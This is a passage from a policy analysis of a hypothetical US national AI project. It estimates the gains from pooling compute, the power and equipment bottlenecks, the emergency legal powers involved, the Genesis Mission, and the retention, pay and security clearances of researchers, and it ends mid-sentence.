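Berg and Ho imagine a project that takes over private AI computers and spends the same share of GDP as NASA did at its 1960s peak, about $244 billion a year for three years. They set aside 20 percent for costs other than hardware. In 2025 a dollar bought 2.2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP per second of computing speed, and they expect that to improve by 30 percent a year. The combined speed of all the chips is then

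0.8 × $244 billion × (1 + 1.3 + 1.3²) × 2.2 × 10¹⁰ ≈ 1.7 × 10²² FLOP per second

Less precise arithmetic doubles the speed, but chips in a real training run reach only about 40 percent of their peak speed. At that rate, a 100-day run would total 1.2 × 10²⁹ FLOP.

Berg and Ho's second calculation starts from the chips that American companies were likely to buy anyway. They value the AI hardware already in the country at $99 billion and project, from Nvidia's sales, about $230 billion more each year. That would amount to 27 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2027. An H100 is an Nvidia chip from 2022, and a newer chip that does twice as many operations per second counts as two. Berg and Ho calculate that running all 27 million for 100 days would provide about 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP. At 40 percent of peak speed, the total would be closer to 1.9 × 10²⁹.

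The second calculation shows that the $244 billion is about what private companies were already on course to spend, so the speedup comes almost entirely from putting the chips under one organization and using them together.

The two-year figure depends on how fast the largest training runs grow. The planned run would be 500 times as large as the one behind Grok 3, xAI's model of early 2025. If the largest runs grow fourfold a year, private developers would reach that size in the second half of 2029, about 4.5 years after Grok 3. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) now gives the growth rate as fivefold a year. At that rate, private developers would reach that size around the end of 2028, and the national project would be only about a year ahead of them.

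A merged project would also be unlikely to use every chip for one run, because that would mean stopping experiments and customer services for more than three months. According to Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, a single frontier training run uses about 2.5 percent of the installed capacity of leading AI chips. The estimate for a run on every chip is best read as an upper limit on what the hardware could do.

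Berg and Ho's estimate of the power required is probably too low. They calculate that 27 million H100-equivalents would need 7.4 gigawatts, more than New York City's average use of 5.7. They appear to assume that chips working at 40 percent of peak speed draw only 40 percent of peak power. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) reports that the 15 million sold by then needed over 10 gigawatts. At the same efficiency, 27 million would need at least 18. Newer chips are more efficient, but powering them would still be harder than Berg and Ho's figure suggests.

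### What a merger gains without new money

Berg and Ho also consider a project that adds no money or power plants. They estimate that pooling alone would give the largest project 4 to 5 times as much compute. If the leading developer's compute grows r-fold each year, having k times as much is worth

log k / log r

years of growth. With k at 4.5 and r at 4, the answer is 1.1 years. This is a one-time gain. The merged project would reach each level of compute about a year sooner than the leading developer would have, but it would not grow any faster afterwards, because pooling chips doesn't produce more of them.

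Newer figures give a slightly smaller gain. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute the five largest American developers owned or rented at the end of 2025.

| Developer | H100-equivalents, December 2025 | All five together, as a multiple | Gain at fourfold growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 3.5 | 11 months |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 3.9 | 12 months |
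| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 5.1 | 14 months |
| Meta | 1.00 million | 6.2 | 16 months |
| xAI | 0.62 million | 10 | 20 months |

The relevant row is the one for the developer that would have led without a merger, so the gain is about 11 months if that is OpenAI and 14 if it is Anthropic. The estimates are uncertain, especially for Google DeepMind, which could have had from 1 million to 2.5 million.

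The gain could shrink further as the industry concentrates. OpenAI's compute roughly quadrupled in 2025, while the world's stock of AI chips tripled. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) calculates that if OpenAI and Anthropic both kept outgrowing the world's stock at that rate, their combined share of the world's AI compute would rise from about 20 percent to about 80 percent within five years. Merging every American developer would then give the larger of the two little more than twice the compute it already had, which is worth about six months.

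These figures cover only compute, but capability also depends on algorithms. If better algorithms cut the FLOP needed for a given result to a third every year, effective compute grows twelvefold a year instead of fourfold, and having 3.5 times as many chips gains only six months. That assumes the extra chips do nothing to improve the algorithms. If algorithmic progress depended entirely on compute for experiments, the gain would be the full 11 months. *AI in 2030* cites some evidence that developing new algorithms depends on compute, so the gain is probably between six and 11 months.

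A government could take over the cloud companies as well as the AI developers. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's count. But much of that compute runs advertising, recommendation systems and other companies' software, and the businesses that rely on it would lose it.

### Private spending has passed Apollo's

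Goldman Sachs' *Global AI Investment Is Forecast to Exceed $1 Trillion in 2026* (2026) puts US AI investment in 2026 at $581 billion. That is 1.8 percent of GDP, compared with 0.8 percent for NASA at its peak and 0.4 percent for the Manhattan Project. The bank forecasts that the share will reach 2.8 percent by 2028.

Other estimates vary because no official statistic separates AI from other investment. Goldman Sachs attributes to AI nearly all of the increase in the largest technology companies' spending since 2022. *The AI boom has doubled computing infrastructure's share of US GDP* (Juniewicz, 2026) counts only data center construction, computers and networking equipment, and finds about 0.8 percent of GDP in the first quarter of 2026. *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) gets 2.4 percent by dividing five companies' worldwide capital spending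 by American GDP, and warns that the ratio is approximate.

Even the lowest figure matches NASA's peak, and it covers only the start of a year of fast growth. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta spent over $210 billion between July and September, 84 percent more than a year earlier. Chip supplies have grown as quickly. Manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents worldwide by the end of 2025. If the stock has tripled again this year, American companies very likely already own more than the 27 million that Berg and Ho expected for the end of 2027.

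Public money could still concentrate spending in a single project. Many companies share the $581 billion, and OpenAI planned to spend only about $50 billion on compute in 2026. A project with $244 billion a year would have nearly five times that amount.

In the short run, the government would struggle to buy more chips than the industry already gets. Microsoft lowered its spending forecast for 2026 by $5 billion because suppliers were late delivering capacity. Its finance chief said, "We still have demand that exceeds supply" (Chittum, 2026, *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*). The price of renting AI chips had risen by about 30 percent by May. Until factories expanded, extra public spending would mostly take chips from other customers, and a priority rating could do that more cheaply. A war over Taiwan could also cut off Nvidia's supply just as the government became willing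 to pay.

The stronger case for public money is that a government could prevent a slowdown by continuing to pay if investors lost patience. Amazon's free cash flow, the cash left after investment, went from a surplus of $14.8 billion to a deficit of $42.4 billion in a year. Alphabet, Google's parent company, lost almost 13 percent of its market value one day in October after disappointing results. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Anthropic had committed to buy roughly $800 billion of compute and had $131 billion on hand.

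It probably could not do so for long. Epoch AI estimates that once frontier developers use most of the world's AI chips, they can keep growing fourfold a year only if total investment more than doubles annually. Three doublings would take investment from $1 trillion to $8 trillion, which is more than total federal spending.

### Why the pool would be smaller than it looks

Many of the pooled chips would already be in use running models for customers. OpenAI serves around a billion people, which took roughly half its compute in 2025. If the other developers divide their compute the same way, the merged project would have about 3 million of its 6 million H100-equivalents available for research and training. The ratio of 3.5 would still hold, because OpenAI also has only half its compute for research. Closing the services would double the compute available for research, which is worth another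 six months, but it would also cut off usage data and the revenue that pays for the chips.

The government would also be combining different kinds of chips. OpenAI mostly uses Nvidia chips but is adding one of its own, Google has its own, and Anthropic rents a mixture that includes about 500,000 H100-equivalents of Amazon's Trainium2 at one campus in Indiana. The H100-equivalent compares only peak speed, and Epoch AI cautions that chips differ in their strengths and weaknesses. Engineers write training software for a particular chip and network, so moving a large training run to different hardware takes work.

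If differences between the developers' chips made 30 percent of the pooled computing power useless, the gain would shrink by only about three months, assuming computing power grows fourfold a year. Anthropic already uses chips from three suppliers, so the problem is evidently manageable. Experiments are easy to divide among different machines because each can run on its own. A single huge training run is harder to divide, and the largest known data center, xAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, contains only 1.5 million H100-equivalents, so a larger run would have to span several sites.

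Even without a merger, developers are moving chips to where they are most useful. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of xAI's older Memphis data center, about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of Colossus 2 for as much as $15 billion a year. A merger would gain less if rivals were already renting out their spare chips.

Some work has to happen in order, however many chips there are. Before a large run, developers carry out smaller trials, often called derisking runs, to find faults that only appear at scale. Berg and Ho suggest that this may partly explain why OpenAI's GPT-4.5 took longer and needed more human effort than expected. More chips can shorten each trial, but researchers still have to understand its results before they design the next one. If a share f of a project's time goes on waiting for computers, k times as many chips makes the whole project faster by a factor of

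1 / (1 − f + f/k)

If f is one half and k is 3.5, the project goes about 1.6 times as fast. The one-half share is made up, and the actual share probably falls as a developer gets more chips, so each addition of chips would help less than the one before.

Pooling could still help once training runs stop getting longer. Longer runs have provided about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018, and Epoch AI thinks this source of growth may run out around 2027. Developers can compensate by using more chips at once, which would be easier for a merged project.

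### Duplicated experiments and lost variety

Rival developers keep their results secret, so they probably repeat many of each other's experiments. This could waste a lot of compute, because experiments use more of it than final training runs. Epoch AI estimates that most of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to research and experiments.

Suppose five developers each run ten experiments, six of which are the same at every developer. Together they run 50 experiments, but only 26 are different, and each developer knows the results of only ten. A merged laboratory could use the same chips to run 50 different experiments and share the results with all its researchers.

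The real saving would be smaller. Researchers try their most promising ideas first, so the experiments that replaced the duplicates would be worth less on average. Some repetition is also useful, because a second team can catch the first team's mistake. And the developers already learn from each other through papers and staff who move between them.

Little direct evidence shows how much AI developers lose by duplicating each other's work. A company that follows the leaders should need fewer experiments, and so should spend a larger share of its research compute on final training runs. Epoch AI looked for this pattern in the accounts of two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Zhipu. Only MiniMax fit the prediction, so the question remains open.

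Sharing trade secrets would help most where another developer knows something useful that the leader doesn't. If OpenAI lacked two independent techniques that each cut the compute needed by 20 percent, learning them would be like having 1.56 times as many chips, or about four months of progress at fourfold annual growth. The government could get some of this benefit without a merger by letting competitors exchange research, but the companies would have little reason to share their best ideas.

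Merging the developers would leave fewer people deciding what to try, so a useful method might be found later. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, the first of the reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Epoch AI measures the ability of the best models with an index that combines many tests. The index had been rising by 6 points a year for models without reasoning, and it has risen by 14 points a year since o1, though other improvements may have contributed to the faster pace. If reasoning explains the whole increase, developing it a year later would have left the best models 8 points lower, or about seven months behind at the new rate. A delay of that size would cancel most or all of what a merger gains from pooling chips.

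Nobody knows whether a merged laboratory would have found the method behind o1 earlier or later than OpenAI did. It would have had more chips for the attempt, but if its managers had preferred another approach, no rival could have proved them wrong. Independent developers also copied the idea quickly. DeepSeek released R1 four months after o1, without access to OpenAI's files. Forcing companies to share good ideas achieves less when those ideas already spread that fast.

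A national project could keep some variety by giving separate teams their own chips and letting them disagree. But that would bring back some of the duplication, and the teams would still depend on the same officials for their budgets. The project would also have to retain the researchers, and many might leave.

### The Genesis Mission

The United States already has a government program that pools data and computers for AI, called the Genesis Mission. President Trump created it by executive order in November 2025, and people soon compared it to the Manhattan Project. The Energy Department leads it, with about 15 agencies taking part. The mission aims to double the productivity and impact of American research within a decade, and the department has chosen 26 scientific and technical challenges for it to work on, according to Nuclear News' *DOE publishes 26 Genesis Mission AI challenges for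 energy and national security* (2026).

The order gave the department 270 days to demonstrate a first working version of a shared platform on at least one challenge, according to ANS's *White House to consolidate data and research under AI-driven Genesis Mission*. The department demonstrated the platform in July, ahead of the 21 August 2026 deadline. The platform gives scientists a single login for companies' frontier models, simulation tools and the national laboratories' datasets, CDO Magazine reports. The first round of funding gives 342 organizations access to a related computing service, the American Science Cloud, according to GovCIO Media.

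The program selected 297 projects from more than 5,000 proposals in its first year, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards* (2026). In October it awarded $159 million to larger, second-phase projects (Graham, *Energy debuts new Genesis Mission, quantum computing initiatives*, 2026). The department has therefore organized quickly by government standards. But these figures measure activity, and it is too early to tell whether research has become more productive.

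The Genesis Mission's budget is tiny compared with the private sector's. Federal agencies have committed more than $5 billion, and companies have promised another $2.5 billion in compute, model access and other help (Wilkinson, 2026, *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*). Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta together invest that much in a little over three days.

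Both chambers of Congress rejected a request for $1.2 billion for the department's AI and quantum office, and a Senate draft would allow about $468 million for Genesis work. Darío Gil, who runs the mission, told Wilkinson that funding was limiting its impact. He has also denied reports that his office was taking money from other research (Zhang 2026, *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*). The think tank IFP has advised the department to simplify its goals and be selective about which parts of the platform it builds itself.

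Genesis also shows that pooling government data takes a lot of work. Gil told Wilkinson that preparing the existing datasets for AI still required "a huge amount of effort". A merged AI developer would have to do the same cleanup. The data could be valuable for models that design materials or predict how a reactor behaves, but measurements from physics experiments probably won't improve a model's writing or programming much.

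So far Genesis has mostly helped scientists use the AI companies' models and has done little to improve them. It set up this exchange without merging its members. Its consortium has grown from about 40 organizations in July to around 70, and the AI companies among them still own their chips and train their own models.

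## Could emergency powers get AI data centers built and powered sooner?

A merged project would own far more chips than any single developer, but it would also need electricity to run them. At current efficiency, the chips that Berg and Ho count on would draw at least 18 gigawatts, not the 7.4 they calculate. They suggest that the government could steer most of the gas-fired capacity planned for 2027, which they put at 8.8 gigawatts, to one project. That would cover less than half of what the chips need, and other customers are waiting for the same power.

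Federal law gives the president and the Energy Department several emergency powers over equipment, electricity and land. Some of these powers can remove a delay, but others only let the government choose who has to wait.

### What takes so long

A developer needs a site, permits, a building, chips and electricity, and works on all of them at once as far as possible. The opening date then depends on whichever arrives last:

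T = max(t₁, t₂, …, tₙ)

Suppose the chips take 12 months, the building 16, the transformers 30 and the gas turbines 48. The data center opens after 48 months, when the turbines arrive. If an emergency order cuts the wait for turbines by 42 months, to six, the data center opens only 18 months sooner, because the transformers still take 30 months.

Those waits are rough, but they resemble what developers have recently faced.

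| Cause of delay | Recent evidence | Federal power that applies |
|---|---|---|
| Grid connection | Often several years; in January 2026 a Google executive said one utility wanted 12 years just to study a connection | Federal grid rules, emergency orders |
| Gas turbines | GE Vernova, a leading maker, began 2026 with about four years of output sold or reserved | Priority ratings |
| Large transformers | About two and a half years on average in mid-2025 | Priority ratings, loans, advance purchases |
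| Chips and memory | SK Hynix and Micron sold all their 2026 high-bandwidth memory before the year began | Priority ratings, but only on companies under US jurisdiction |
| Federal environmental review | About two years for a full study, but many private sites need none | Exemptions |
| Local consent | Months, or a permanent refusal | Federal land |
| Construction labor | A trade group estimated that US builders needed 349,000 extra workers in 2026 | Visas, training money |

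Labor may be the hardest of these for the federal government to fix. An electrician's apprenticeship takes four or five years, and the government can't draft workers under the Defense Production Act. If it offered higher pay, it would mostly attract electricians from other sites, including other data centers.

### What the Defense Production Act allows

Title I of the act covers priorities and allocations. A company that receives a rated order must pass the rating on to its own suppliers, so a rating on a turbine order also applies to the firm that casts the blades. Allocation lets the government divide a scarce material among its users. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026), the president must first find that the material is scarce, critical and essential to national defense, and that the government can't otherwise meet its needs without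 causing "appreciable hardship" in the civilian market.

In March 2026 Trump gave the Energy Department direct authority under the Defense Production Act over allocation for energy needs, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Trump's DPA Play*. Officials apparently have not yet used a priority rating for a commercial AI data center. They have used the act, or threatened to, for AI purposes that had little to do with speed. In 2023 President Biden relied on it to make developers report large training runs, and in February 2026 the Pentagon threatened to invoke it to make Anthropic drop its limits on military use.

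The act applies only within the United States. The government could make Nvidia, an American company, fill a rated customer's orders first, but it could not require factories in Taiwan or South Korea to produce more chips or memory.

The act also doesn't let the government seize power plants. Berg and Ho propose expanding the power supply of a large data center project in Abilene, Texas, or Homer City, Pennsylvania, partly by requisitioning electricity from nearby plants. But Congress let the part of the act that allowed requisitioning expire in 1953, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog. A year earlier, the Supreme Court had ruled that President Truman could not seize steel mills without authority from Congress. The government might try to get the same result through allocation, by telling plants whom to supply, but a plant owner would probably sue.

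Title III provides money instead of orders, through loans, loan guarantees, purchases and purchase commitments for companies that expand production. On 20 April 2026 Trump signed five findings that opened this money to the energy industry. The White House's *Presidential Determination No. 2026-10* (2026) covers transformers, circuit breakers and other grid equipment, and attributes the shortage partly to limited domestic production and reliance on imports. *Presidential Determination No. 2026-09* (2026) covers large energy projects, including the cost of preparing sites and getting permits. Both waive the usual requirement that Congress approve spending of more than $50 million on any one shortage.

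The law firm Foley & Lardner notes in *Defense Production Act Determinations Could Reshape Domestic Energy and Infrastructure Strategy* that the findings do not require companies to do anything. The findings also provided no new money. The Federation of American Scientists identified the remainder of $1 billion from a 2025 law as one possible source of funding. The Pentagon requested $30.4 billion for the act in fiscal 2027, nearly 100 times what Congress had provided for the year before, but $30 billion of that depended on a separate budget bill.

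In October 2026 the government began announcing awards under the Defense Production Act. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department to Use Defense Production Act Funding to Restart American Refinery* (2026) announces up to $150 million for oil refineries and related facilities. Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026) reports another award for a pipeline to carry natural gas from Pennsylvania to New York. Boudreau's *DOE turns to defense funds to squeeze more from power grid* (2026) reports that the department also turned to the act to get more out of the existing grid when an older grant program ran low. Oil refineries do almost nothing for data centers, but the grid money could help them indirectly.

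### An act that keeps expiring

As of early December 2026, most of the act's powers were due to expire on 11 December. Congress had extended them from 30 September in a stopgap law (Senate Appropriations Committee, *Division B—Authorizing Extensions*, 2026). Taxpayers for Common Sense counts at least two earlier lapses in the past 40 years, one from October 1990 to August 1991 and the other in October and November 2025. During a lapse, agencies can't issue new rated contracts or add ratings to existing ones, according to the law firm Haynes Boone, though they can arguably keep placing orders under contracts that already carry a rating. Developers who planned to rely on ratings for several years would therefore want to sign their main contracts early.

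A House bill would renew the act until 2031 but allow ratings only during a declared national emergency, natural disaster or public health emergency. This limit would probably not stop Trump from rating turbines, because he declared an energy emergency in January 2025. An amendment submitted to the House Rules Committee (2026) in June would matter more, because it would limit control over the civilian distribution of any material to one year, with a possible extension of 180 days. The current wait for a turbine is much longer than that.

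### What a priority rating does to a queue

GE Vernova ended 2025 with orders and reservations for 83 gigawatts of gas turbines and planned to be producing 20 gigawatts a year by mid-2026. To use rounder numbers, suppose a manufacturer has a queue of 80 gigawatts and makes 20 a year, and an AI project needs 10.

Without a rating, the project waits four years for its first turbine and another six months for the last. With one, the manufacturer starts on its order immediately and finishes it in six months. Everybody else's turbines arrive six months late. If B is the existing queue, r is yearly output and q is the size of the rated order, then

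gain to the project = q × (B / r) = 10 × 4 = 40 gigawatt-years

loss to the others = B × (q / r) = 80 × 0.5 = 40 gigawatt-years

The two are always equal, because the rating does not change how many turbines leave the factory.

So the effect on AI depends on who else is in the queue. If half of the 80 gigawatts were for other AI data centers, those data centers would lose 20 gigawatt-years, and AI as a whole would gain 20 at the expense of utilities, factories and foreign buyers. If AI companies had placed all the orders, the AI industry would gain nothing overall. One developer could still train a larger model sooner, which might be enough to advance frontier AI.

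The loss would be somewhat smaller than the formula implies. Some buyers reserve turbines years before their sites will be ready, so a six-month delay would hardly affect them. The government can also shift more of the loss abroad by using Title I to require manufacturers to serve domestic customers before foreign ones.

Expanding production is slower, but it adds turbines. At 20 gigawatts a year, the manufacturer needs 4.5 years to fill all 90 gigawatts of orders. If it raises output to 24 gigawatts a year after two years, it needs about 4.1 years, and the last customer gets its turbines five months sooner. But GE Vernova already planned to reach 24 gigawatts by 2028 with its own money, so subsidizing that expansion would add nothing. Public money would instead have to pay for factories that manufacturers consider too risky to build. They have reason to be cautious, because turbine orders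 collapsed after a boom around 2000.

A promise to buy the surplus would address that fear, much as Operation Warp Speed's contracts did for vaccine makers. Such a promise would suit transformers better than turbines, because utilities also need to replace many old transformers and would keep buying them if AI investment fell.

### Emergency electricity orders

Section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act lets the energy secretary order power plants to run and order temporary grid connections during wartime, a sudden rise in electricity demand, or a supply shortage. An order that conflicts with environmental law lasts at most 90 days, but the secretary can renew it.

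Energy Secretary Chris Wright has used this emergency power mainly to stop old plants from closing. In May 2025, eight days before the J.H. Campbell coal plant in Michigan was due to retire, he ordered it to stay open, and he has renewed the order repeatedly. The plant can produce about 1.4 gigawatts, enough to run about 2 million H100-equivalents at recent efficiency, which is more than OpenAI had at the end of 2025. The order did not assign the electricity to data centers, but more supply makes it easier for a region to connect them.

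Unlike a priority rating, these orders preserve generating capacity, but electricity customers pay for it. The plant's owner reported a net cost of $80 million for roughly the first four months, and federal regulators let it recover the money from customers across much of the Midwest. Michigan and several environmental groups challenged the order in court, arguing that no emergency existed.

An order can't make a broken plant work. In December 2025, Wright ordered a coal unit in Craig, Colorado, to stay available, but a failed valve had already kept it out of service for more than a week.

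During a winter storm the following month, Wright let grid operators call on backup generators at data centers and other large sites, making data centers a source of extra power for everyone else. Section 202(c) might also allow him to order a utility to connect a new data center, because it covers temporary connections and sudden increases in demand. But few companies would spend billions of dollars on a site whose electricity depended on a 90-day order.

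### Permits and federal land

The government can remove procedural delays more easily because it created many of them. On 23 July 2025 Trump ordered agencies to speed up federal permits for data centers that add more than 100 megawatts of demand, along with their power lines and other supporting equipment. He also told agencies to use or create exemptions from detailed environmental review. Under the order, federal funding that covers less than half of a project's cost is presumed not to trigger such a review by itself. The White House's *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives* describes the order as making federal permitting faster but gives no figures.

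The main limitation is that federal environmental review applies only to federal decisions. A company that builds on private land with its own money may not need a federal decision, in which case an exemption would save it no time. Where a full review applies, an exemption could save about two years, but it would mean knowing less about the effects on air and water.

The gains from the new policy can be small. One result came in January 2026, when the Army Corps of Engineers revised a general permit for construction in wetlands to explicitly cover data centers. Developers can use it instead of applying for an individual permit, but only if they destroy no more than half an acre of wetland, and large AI campuses cover hundreds of acres.

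Federal land would help more, because local zoning generally doesn't bind the federal government on its own property. In July 2025 the Energy Department chose the Idaho National Laboratory, Oak Ridge, Paducah in Kentucky and Savannah River in South Carolina as sites for AI data centers. It wanted data centers operating there by the end of 2027, about two and a half years after the selection. That would not be especially fast by private standards, though the sites have space, security and a history of heavy industry. A developer at Oak Ridge would still have to wait in line for turbines and transformers.

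### Connecting before the grid is ready

Changing the rules for grid connection could help most without taking power from anyone else. Utilities build for the few hours each year when demand peaks, so the grid has spare capacity most of the time. Researchers at Duke University estimated in 2025 that US power systems could take on 76 gigawatts of new demand if those customers agreed to use less power when the grid was under strain, with the cuts totaling 0.25 percent of their yearly consumption.

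Giving up a little computing in exchange for an earlier connection makes sense for AI training. A developer that gives up 0.25 percent of its computing loses the equivalent of 22 hours a year, while one that waits a year for a guaranteed connection loses the whole year. Developers can also save a training run's progress and pause it. Services for paying customers are harder to interrupt, but a company could move some of them to another region or use backup generators.

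In October 2025 Wright directed the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates interstate transmission, to consider common rules for connecting customers that use more than 20 megawatts. His proposal included faster studies for customers that could reduce their demand or brought their own power supply. He asked for final action by 30 April 2026. In December 2025 FERC separately ordered PJM, which runs the grid in all or part of 13 eastern states, to write clearer terms for data centers beside power plants.

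States object to some of this because they regulate sales of electricity to final customers and normally decide where power plants and data centers can go. A broad federal rule would likely lead to a court fight over where transmission ends and local service begins. Even under an undisputed rule, a data center can't connect to a substation that lacks a necessary transformer until one arrives.

### Prices, courts and voters

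Much of the resistance is about electricity bills. PJM pays power plants to be available when demand is highest, and the price it pays rose from $29 per megawatt per day in 2024–25 to $329 in 2026–27. Data centers were a major cause, though plant closures and changes to PJM's rules also contributed. By July 2026, both Congress and the White House were trying to stop large data centers from shifting grid costs onto other customers, according to *White House Expands Data Center Ratepayer Pledge* (Patel, 2026). Making developers pay for their own power lines and plants may reduce opposition, but they would still have to wait for the equipment.

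Local governments can block a project altogether. Local opposition blocked or delayed $98 billion of projects between late March and June 2025, according to the research group Data Center Watch. Trump said in September 2026 that communities should oppose data centers only if they wanted to "end up being backwards and poor" (TechSpot, *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers*, 2026).

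On 3 November 2026, voters sided against data centers in nearly every local ballot measure on the subject. Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* cites CNBC's count of 41 measures in 10 states. The industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota, according to Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*, and opponents cited utility bills, water use and air pollution. These places chose to vote on the question, so they are probably more hostile to data centers than the average town.

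Washington could override many local objections to data centers. It could build on federal land or take private land and pay compensation, as the Army did for the Manhattan Project. Congress could also copy the law on interstate gas pipelines, which lets a company with federal approval take land along the route over local objections. No such law exists for data centers, and proposing one would be politically risky for members of Congress after the November election results. An override might also unite opponents who have so far fought separate projects, and if a site takes three years to build, the override would have to survive at least one national election.

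### Four months in Memphis

In 2024 xAI installed 100,000 Nvidia chips in Memphis in 122 days for a project called Colossus. Berg and Ho note that 16 months would normally be very impressive for a project like this. xAI saved time by using an empty appliance factory instead of putting up a building. The local grid could at first supply only a small part of the roughly 150 megawatts Colossus needed, so xAI brought in gas turbines on trailers.

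xAI also did not wait for an air permit. The Southern Environmental Law Center, which represents opponents of the project, counted as many as 35 turbines at the site while the company had no permit for them. xAI argued that temporary turbines did not need one. The county approved a permit for 15 turbines in July 2025, about a year after the site started running, and the civil rights group NAACP threatened to sue over the pollution. A government could legalize this approach by waiving the permit, but it could hardly have made the first stage much faster, because most of the remaining time went on installing and connecting machines.

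Government help could make more of a difference at larger sites. A 7.4-gigawatt project would be about 50 times the size of the first Colossus, too large to power with generators on trailers. Berg and Ho cite an Epoch AI estimate that power plants of more than 3 gigawatts take about five years to build, judging by past projects. They think state backing could shorten this a lot, and point to Egypt, where the German company Siemens built 14.4 gigawatts of gas-fired plants in about two and a half years. Egypt's government wanted the plants urgently and made the deal directly with the company. But it placed the order in 2015, when turbine makers had spare manufacturing capacity.

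An American government project starting now would need priority over customers who have already paid deposits. With priority ratings on its orders for turbines and transformers, federal land and exemptions from review, it could plausibly open a multi-gigawatt site a year or two before a private company that started at the same time. Part of that gain would come from delaying other AI developers' sites. The gain would shrink if private companies kept avoiding the equipment queue, as many already do by using smaller engines, fuel cells and generators adapted from old aircraft engines.

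Government control could also slow construction. In *America's Superintelligence Project*, Harris and Harris (2025) draw on interviews with more than 100 specialists, including executives who design and build data centers, to argue that a national project would need new data centers with security designed in from the start. They warn that the United States relies on China for key components that a manufacturer could modify for spying or sabotage, and that replacing those suppliers would take years. They would accept some compromises, because refusing every Chinese part could delay the project too long. But if officials insisted on American transformers, the project would have fewer factories to order from, and those factories would fill orders more slowly, even though a priority rating would put the project's orders first.

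## Would the researchers stay, and could they work under secrecy?

A national project would need people who know how to train frontier models, as well as data centers. In *The Project*, a 2024 essay from *Situational Awareness*, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner predicts that the government will move a core team of a few hundred researchers to a secure site by about 2028. He expects them to face extreme vetting, constant monitoring and less freedom to leave. The engineers who look after the chips, data and software would probably bring the total into the low thousands.

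The researchers matter because much of what they know, such as which results from small trials hold up in a large training run, isn't written down. In 2021 seven former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, and two years later it released a chatbot that competed with OpenAI's. When OpenAI's board dismissed CEO Sam Altman in November 2023, more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to move to Microsoft, and within five days the board agreed to reinstate him.

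A merged project could lose many of its researchers and still have more than any one developer had before. If five developers with 500 core researchers each merged and half of the researchers quit, 1,250 would remain. But the researchers with the best offers elsewhere would probably leave first, and a whole team might leave together. If the only people who understood a training system left, the others would have to work out how it worked.

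### Citizenship and clearances

No official figure exists for the share of foreign citizens at the frontier developers. The think tank MacroPolo used papers at a major conference to identify leading AI researchers at American institutions in 2022. It found that 38 percent had taken their first degree in China and 37 percent in the United States. These figures are only a rough guide to the share of foreign citizens at the developers, because some of the researchers have become Americans and the count includes universities.

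A security clearance normally requires US citizenship. Noncitizens with rare skills can get limited access, but not to anything the United States would refuse to share with their government, so a Chinese citizen could see almost nothing useful. An immigrant usually must hold a green card for five years before applying for citizenship, and Chinese and Indian applicants can wait years for the green card. Naturalized citizens can get clearances, but investigators look closely at their relatives abroad.

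Presidents set most of these rules by executive order and could relax them. Enrico Fermi was still an Italian citizen when his team ran the first nuclear reactor in 1942. But a government that took over AI partly to keep it from China would find it politically hard to admit Chinese citizens.

Citizens have to wait for clearances too, and in early 2025 a top secret clearance took about eight months on average. Companies also need their own clearance to handle classified information, and Anthropic's took 18 months. The government could process AI staff first, grant interim clearances and let people do unclassified work in the meantime. If it instead stopped everyone's work for eight months, it would lose more than half of the 11 to 14 months that a merger might gain from pooling chips.

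### Pay and shares

The maximum salary on the general federal pay scale is $197,200 in 2026. OpenAI's average employee received about $1.5 million in shares alone in 2025, according to the Wall Street Journal, which is more than seven times as much. Meta reportedly offered a few researchers packages of more than $100 million.

A national project could afford to compete on pay. Paying 1,000 researchers $5 million each would cost $5 billion a year, about 2 percent of the $244 billion budget that Berg and Ho imagine. The difficulty is legal and political. Congress has allowed exceptions to federal pay limits, and the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federally owned power company, paid its chief executive about $10 million in 2023. An exception for thousands of people who are already rich would be harder to defend.

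Shares are a bigger problem because a state-owned laboratory couldn't offer any. In a takeover the government would have to compensate existing shareholders, including staff, and the sums would be huge. Anthropic was worth roughly $1.75 trillion after its first day of public trading in November 2026, according to the Associated Press. If the government paid employees everything at once, many could afford to retire. It would do better to pay part of the money over several years to those who stayed, much as companies do with unvested shares.

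Employees would also lose influence. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's prospectus as letting the founders and employees together overrule the trust that helps govern the company. Staff probably vary in how much they care about this influence compared with the money. Landymore (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO Says His Employees Are a Bunch of Untrustworthy Rats* that Amodei is concerned that new hires aren't there for the company's mission.

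### What a contractor can avoid

The contractor arrangement at Los Alamos also avoids the federal pay scale, because the scientists work for the contractor. The Energy Department uses this arrangement at 16 of its 17 national laboratories. In 2025, the government would reimburse contractors no more than $671,000 per employee, but agencies can make narrow exceptions for scientists and engineers whose skills they need.

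The laboratories can also employ foreign citizens on unclassified work, but classified work requires a clearance, and the nuclear weapons laboratories have extra restrictions on visitors from countries such as China and Russia. Becoming a contractor would therefore solve little of an AI company's citizenship problem. The company could keep much of its pay structure, but it would have to replace employees' shares with cash.

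### Compartments and the Los Alamos colloquium

Secrecy would change the work itself. In a compartmented project, people learn only what they need for their own task. If n researchers work in m equal compartments, the chance that any two of them can talk freely is

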